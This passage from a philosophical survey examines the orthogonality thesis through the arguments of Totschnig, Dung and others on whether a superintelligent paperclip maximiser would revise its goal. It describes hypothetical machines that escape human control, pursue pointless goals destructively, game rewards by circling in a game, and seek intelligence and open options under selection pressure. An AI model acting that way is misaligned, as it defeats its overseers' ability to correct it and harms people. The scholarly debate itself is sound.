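He thinks the argument fails because a machine's goal depends on its understanding of the world. For one thing, what the goal means depends on that understanding. Steve Petersen had asked whether something still counts as a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and everyone who might have used the clip. If the machine decides that it doesn't, it won't turn the universe into paperclips.

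Petersen wondered whether we could avoid this problem by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects. Totschnig thinks we couldn't, because even exact measurements rely on physical theories. Scientists define the metre, for example, as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second. The machine might come to reject these theories, and it would then be like someone today who is told to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

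This seems right, and it means that we can't be sure what a maximiser would eventually make. But a new interpretation of its goal might be no less harmful. If the machine decided that real paperclips need paper, it might cover half the planet in paper and the other half in paperclips, and most of us would still find its goal pointless.

Totschnig's other, more ambitious argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force from some value the goal serves, and isn't just a brute fact. Totschnig concludes that the machine would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it, given the values it recognised. He expects it to revise its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the machine's own will. He therefore thinks that both the fear of a paperclip maximiser and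 the hope of keeping a superhuman machine under our control are unfounded.

In effect, Totschnig expects the machine to demand evaluative intelligibility, as Anscombe did. Velleman's aim wouldn't lead it to demand this. Quinn's man could realise that nothing counts in favour of turning on radios and still go on turning them on. A machine might likewise understand that its goal had no justification, and not mind. Totschnig would need to show that a machine that understood this would have to mind.

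### Dung on moral superintelligence

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, grants that cleverness and moral competence seem to go together. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg is an exception. Armstrong had listed less admirable scientists, including the vindictive Isaac Newton and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. None of these examples is strong evidence about machines, since all these people had human motives.

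The philosopher Peter Railton offers a better argument. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, we couldn't easily remove a machine's moral abilities without damaging its other abilities. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon add that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligent machine should be able to do so too.

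Dung replies that these are claims about ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about motivation. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. It might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to, because reconsidering wouldn't make more paperclips. People do reconsider their goals, but Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to breathe, which we don't revise either.

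He then considers an argument that Olle Häggström built from views in moral philosophy. If there are objective moral truths, and we can know them, a superintelligent machine would know them. Moral internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that he ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If that is also true, the machine would have some motivation to act morally. These views are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent towards internalism, though Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

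Dung answers that internalism is about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists could accept that this might happen, but they would say that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Similarly, if a machine without the aim that Velleman thinks action requires fills the world with paperclips, he can deny that it has performed any actions, but we would be no safer.

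Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward. Researchers can train capable systems on very simple rewards, such as the score in a video game. Some systems have raised their score without playing the game as its designers intended, for instance by going round in circles indefinitely. If the reward determines a system's final goal, its skill and goal seem independent.

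Dung acknowledges that the reward may not determine the final goals of systems that learn in other ways. He also leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligent machine would need. To refute the orthogonality thesis, he says, one would have to show that a machine can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals.

A defender of Velleman could try to show this for the aim of making sense. Perhaps no machine could learn to carry out long plans unless it wanted its own behaviour to be intelligible. If so, every capable planner would share at least one aim. But if that aim is weak, a planner's only other aim could still be to make paperclips.

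### Newer replies

Some recent writers deny that intelligence and goals are as separate as Dung thinks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Organisms evolved to perceive, learn and reason about what they needed to survive and flourish, so evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden". Bostrom could agree about organisms, since he also expects an evolved alien to care about food and safety. The argument gives us reason to think that an intelligence needs *some* values to guide its learning, but a paperclip maximiser would meet that condition, since its goal would lead it to learn about materials such as steel.

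*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis and concludes that a machine needs more than intelligence. It distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal well, from wisdom, which includes asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. On this view, nothing is wrong with the maximiser's intelligence, and it fails only because it never asks that question. Designers would therefore have to provide for wisdom separately, because they couldn't expect it to appear as the machine got smarter.

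*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, grants that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible but doubts that it would last. When machines compete and improve themselves, those whose goals already include becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open should have an advantage. The post argues that if machines converge on any goal in the long run, it will be intelligence itself rather than paperclips or human morality.

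This kind of pressure could make maximisers rare without giving any of them a reason to change. It also depends on competition, so it wouldn't affect a maximiser that had already got rid of its rivals. Even among rivals, the advantage might be small, because a machine that wants paperclips has good reason to become more intelligent in order to make them.
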